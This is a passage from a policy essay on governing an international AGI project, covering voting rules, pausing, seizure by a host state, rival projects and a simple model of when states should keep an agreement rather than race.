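The amount of delay depends on the voting rule. In the earlier example of nine states that each favour a proposal with probability 0.9, unanimity passed 39 per cent of proposals. MacAskill's founders' test, which requires the support of the United States and at least five of the other eight, would pass 90 per cent, nearly all of those the United States supports. If governments usually want similar things, the allies' power to block causes little delay. If they are as likely to oppose a proposal as to support it, only 18 per cent pass, but this reflects real disagreement, and most of them may want a pause.

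Whether a project can pause without falling behind depends on its lead. A project twelve months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for six disputes of 60 days each, the period after which Intelsat's early rules made agreement easier. MacAskill would fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly to get such a lead. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop. But a project can use up its lead only once, and its members may disagree about whether the current danger justifies doing so.

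### Seizure by the host state

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreigners' access to two AI models within hours. It could do the same to a joint project on its territory, whatever the treaty said about ownership. Belfield mentions the Manhattan Project. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to it, but the United States shut them out after the war.

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec in August 1943 that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. This gave Britain a formal veto over American use of the bomb, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, made it illegal to share atomic secrets with any country. The veto had not given Britain the means to make a bomb, and in 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for a limited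 exchange of information.

The kill switches and divided keys are meant to prevent this, but they have to work before the host acts. Copying a model's weights is much quicker than seizing a data centre, and allies might notice too late. Data centres abroad are a better safeguard if they already hold a working copy of the model. The American government would then have less to gain from a seizure, because its allies would still have the model. But each extra copy makes the model easier to steal, and MacAskill, like Belfield, worries a great deal about theft.

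Bostrom relies more on domestic politics. If many rich and powerful Americans own shares alongside foreigners, they have a reason to defend everyone's property rights. This may protect foreign owners' profits better than their influence, because a government could keep paying them dividends while denying them access to the model.

### A rival outside the body

A project's votes don't bind countries that stay out of it. Under Forethought's plan, countries that train large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Those that refrain would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

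China would have little formal influence even if it joined. As a country in good standing, it would receive a bit less than 1 per cent of the ownership, based mainly on its population. If it also bought everything on sale, it would have about 24 per cent, short of the third it would need to block a major decision alone. It would have no part in the founders' test. China would give up its own frontier models and let nine other governments, all American or allied, decide what replaced them.

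Bostrom thinks that rival powers would have reasons to keep their own projects under any of these plans, including his. Owning shares might make them hurry less. Allies could also run a rival project. The bridge powers' partnership would be one, and MacAskill lists the threat to build such a project among the ways to persuade the United States to share control. He also wants the smaller democracies to form a coalition so that they can negotiate with Washington as a group.

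### What might persuade the United States or China to accept being outvoted

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would accept that other states could sometimes block it. They could never outvote it, because nothing could pass without American support. In return, the United States would get money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips.

It is uncertain how much the smaller founders' money would matter to the United States. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Nobody pays for the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing, so the eight smaller founders would have to contribute about $167 billion of the $1 trillion. Abecassis and colleagues project only $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028. They also report that American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI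 infrastructure in 2025, so the United States may not need its allies' money, though access to Dutch machines and Korean memory would be harder to replace.

Fear of a catastrophe might persuade a leading state to accept more. Aarne and Petrie model two states that can either keep an agreement or race for dominance. A simple version of their reasoning gives the present balance of power a value of 1 and counts both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Let v be the value of winning the race, q a state's chance of winning it if there is no catastrophe, c the chance of a catastrophe during the race, and A the value of the agreement. The state should keep the agreement if:

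A > (1 − c) × q × v, or c > 1 − A ÷ (qv)

A state that values winning at 1.5 (v = 1.5) and has a 75 per cent chance of it (q = 0.75) should keep an agreement that fully preserves the balance (A = 1) when it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie's own calculation gives about 10 per cent. If the other members can outvote the state, the agreement is worth less to it, and at A = 0.8 the threshold rises to 29 per cent. Even with a veto, a state that has a 90 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 3 should keep the agreement only if it thinks the risk is above 63 per cent. A state with a 30 per cent chance of winning the same prize should keep an agreement with a veto even if it sees no risk.

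The leading state is therefore harder to persuade, and its view of its own lead matters as much as its view of the danger. Uncertainty about who will lead in a few years would make it easier to persuade because, as Buchanan and Tullock argued, a government that doesn't know which side of future votes it will be on has less to fear from a majority.

States would also be more willing to risk being outvoted if the vote covered a narrow subject. The United States and China might both let others outvote them on technical standards for testing models, while keeping a veto over whether they may train one. Aarne and Petrie suspect that promises each side can verify would be more stable than rules locked into chips, because a state that caught the other cheating could respond at once.

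If both countries insist on a veto over every important decision, they will still have to agree on what happens when one of them uses it. The country that is behind in AI should prefer a rule that training requires permission, and it has the most to offer while the gap is small. Aarne and Petrie expect such a country to use its military and economic strength early to demand guarantees that preserve the balance of power. The leading country would rather promise not to attack anyone and keep developing its AI, and it can refuse the other's demands more easily each year it stays ahead.
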